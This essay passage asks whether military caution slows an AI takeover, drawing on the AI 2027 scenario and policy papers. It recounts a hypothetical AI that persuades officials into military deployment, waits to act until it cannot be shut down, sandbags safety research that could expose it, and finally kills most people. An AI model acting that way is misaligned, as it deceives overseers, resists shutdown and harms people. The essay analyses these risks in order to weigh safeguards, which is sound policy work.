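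In AI 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders by December 2027. It persuades the armed forces only in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons and that Agent-5 can supply the defences. Senior officers put aside "their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop". Governments waive regulations for new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. In 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

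The officers in this story are cautious, but their caution gives way to fear of a rival. Good test results add to the pressure to deploy. AI 2027's short summary gives the AI's "stellar performance" on tests as one reason the government deploys it so widely. A scenario like this is not evidence that events will go this way, since its writers choose what each character does, but pressure from a rival is plausible. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the idea that countries are in a true arms race over AI, but warns that belief in a race could lead them to cut corners on testing.

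*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies the warning to people who worry about takeover. It argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race and "speculative" existential risks to replace traditional safety methods with vaguer ones, and so helped the military adopt AI under lower standards. It therefore treats the older engineering standards as a protection worth defending, and they probably are for the many military systems that can kill people by malfunctioning. But traditional safety methods don't search for hidden goals, so general-purpose models would need additional checks.

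### Would a takeover need the military's consent?

An AI capable of taking over might not need anyone in the military to approve it. It could hack military systems, build its own weapons, or persuade politicians to give the orders. If so, strict weapons testing would do little to stop it.

This objection assumes that the AI is already far more capable than the people and systems defending against it when it acts, and that it can get physical power without help. AI 2027 partly supports the objection. It says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control, and the rush to put Agent-5 into the military comes after that. The most important decision in the scenario was the committee's vote, which would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides, and which didn't involve a test range or weapons review.

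But the same story shows why consent would be useful even to a very capable AI. In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people might still switch it off. It spends the next two years getting permission for factories, robots and weapons. If the armed forces had refused, it might have had to wait longer or take a bigger risk.

The military's consent matters more if the AI is less capable than Agent-5. An AI that is good enough for officers to trust, but can't defeat a well-defended network, may be able to get weapons only if the military gives it them. Military caution therefore helps most against AIs in this middle range, and it will offer little protection overall if AIs pass through that range in a few months.

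Forces that can fight without AI also have some value when an AI gains power elsewhere. In AI 2027, officials agree on a system for the emergency shutdown of any data centre where they detect something suspicious. If a rogue AI resisted, a government might need soldiers to enter the building and cut the power. They could do that more safely if their radios, maps and orders did not depend on the same AI.

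### How much is delay worth?

Even if military caution only delays deployment, it may give researchers time to learn how to check these systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10 percent chance of having the wrong goals, and that each year there is a 20 percent chance that somebody finds a test that reliably detects them. If the military waits two years and uses any test that turns up, the chance that it deploys a bad system falls from 10 percent to 6.4 percent. Waiting six months lowers it to 8.9 percent, and waiting one month lowers it to 9.8 percent. Time spent waiting for approval helps as much as time spent on testing, provided that researchers somewhere are making progress.

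That is a large proviso. OpenAI's *International Security* describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on underwater sensors tenfold from 2030. By the time the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, science would already be 50 years past where people had expected it to be at the end of the submarine's life. If research on checking AI sped up as much, a one-year delay would allow ten years' worth of that research, and the 10 percent in the example would fall to about 1 percent. If only weapons and AI capabilities sped up, a system that testers had finished checking might be obsolete before anyone used it, and its replacement might be harder to check.

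AI 2027 also raises the possibility that the AI under suspicion is doing the safety research. In its scenario, an AI called Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of that research that might expose it. A delay under those conditions would give more time to the AI as well as to the people investigating it.

Delay also has drawbacks. CFR's *DOD's AI Balancing Act* warns that extreme scepticism could stall important technology and help less scrupulous rivals. It also reports that simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced how often language models escalated simulated crises. Reducing some alarming faults may therefore take an afternoon rather than years. An instruction is weaker protection against a model with its own aims, which might follow it only when convenient.

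In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande make the case against waiting more bluntly: "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." They say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement, although earlier in the paper they say that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in drones. They recommend that the US start experimenting now in training exercises and carefully analyze how the systems behave and where they fail. This is compatible with a good deal of caution, because an army can use an AI every day in exercises and learn from it while refusing to let it give orders in a war.

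Delaying one route achieves little if the others stay open. An army might spend two years testing a model before letting it direct drones, but meanwhile let the same model write the drones' software and manage the network that carries their orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that legislatures set rules for the most sensitive government uses of AI, including military ones, and suggests the annual defence bill as a practical place for them. Such a law could require the army to consider everything a model was already doing before giving it another job.
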